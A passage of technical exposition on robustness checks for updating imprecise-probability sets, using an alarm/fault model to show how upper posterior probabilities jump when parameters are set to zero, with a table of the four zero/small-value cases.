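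The analyst can avoid this error when finitely many distributions generate the set and each gives the observation positive probability. Caprio and colleagues prove that the convex hull of the updated distributions is then the whole updated set. In the alarm model, four distributions generate the set, one for each combination of the extreme fault probabilities and false-alarm rates. When *f* = 0, one of them assigns zero probability to the alarm, so regular extension drops it, but updating another immediately gives the upper bound of 1.

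An analyst can also miss an instability by checking derivatives with respect to only some of the parameters. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) describes a *sensitivity value*, the rate at which a posterior probability changes with a likelihood, and treats a value below 1 as a sign that small changes have little effect. At *h* = 0.001 and *f* = 0, the upper probability of a fault has a sensitivity value of 0 with respect to the alarm's 0.9 detection rate, and its derivative with respect to *h* is also 0. But its derivative with respect to *f* is about −1,100.

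A better test is to replace each zero in the model with a small positive number, and each small positive number with zero, both separately and together. In the alarm model, using 0.001 as the small number gives four cases.

| | *f* = 0 | *f* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| *h* = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *h* = 0.001 | 1 | 0.47 |

The entries are the upper probabilities of a fault after an alarm, under regular extension. Repeating the calculation with 0.000001 instead of 0.001 gives almost the same four numbers, which shows that the upper probability jumps at zero. Each parameter that might be zero doubles the number of cases, so in a large model the analyst can test only some combinations, starting with the parameters that determine the probability of the observation.
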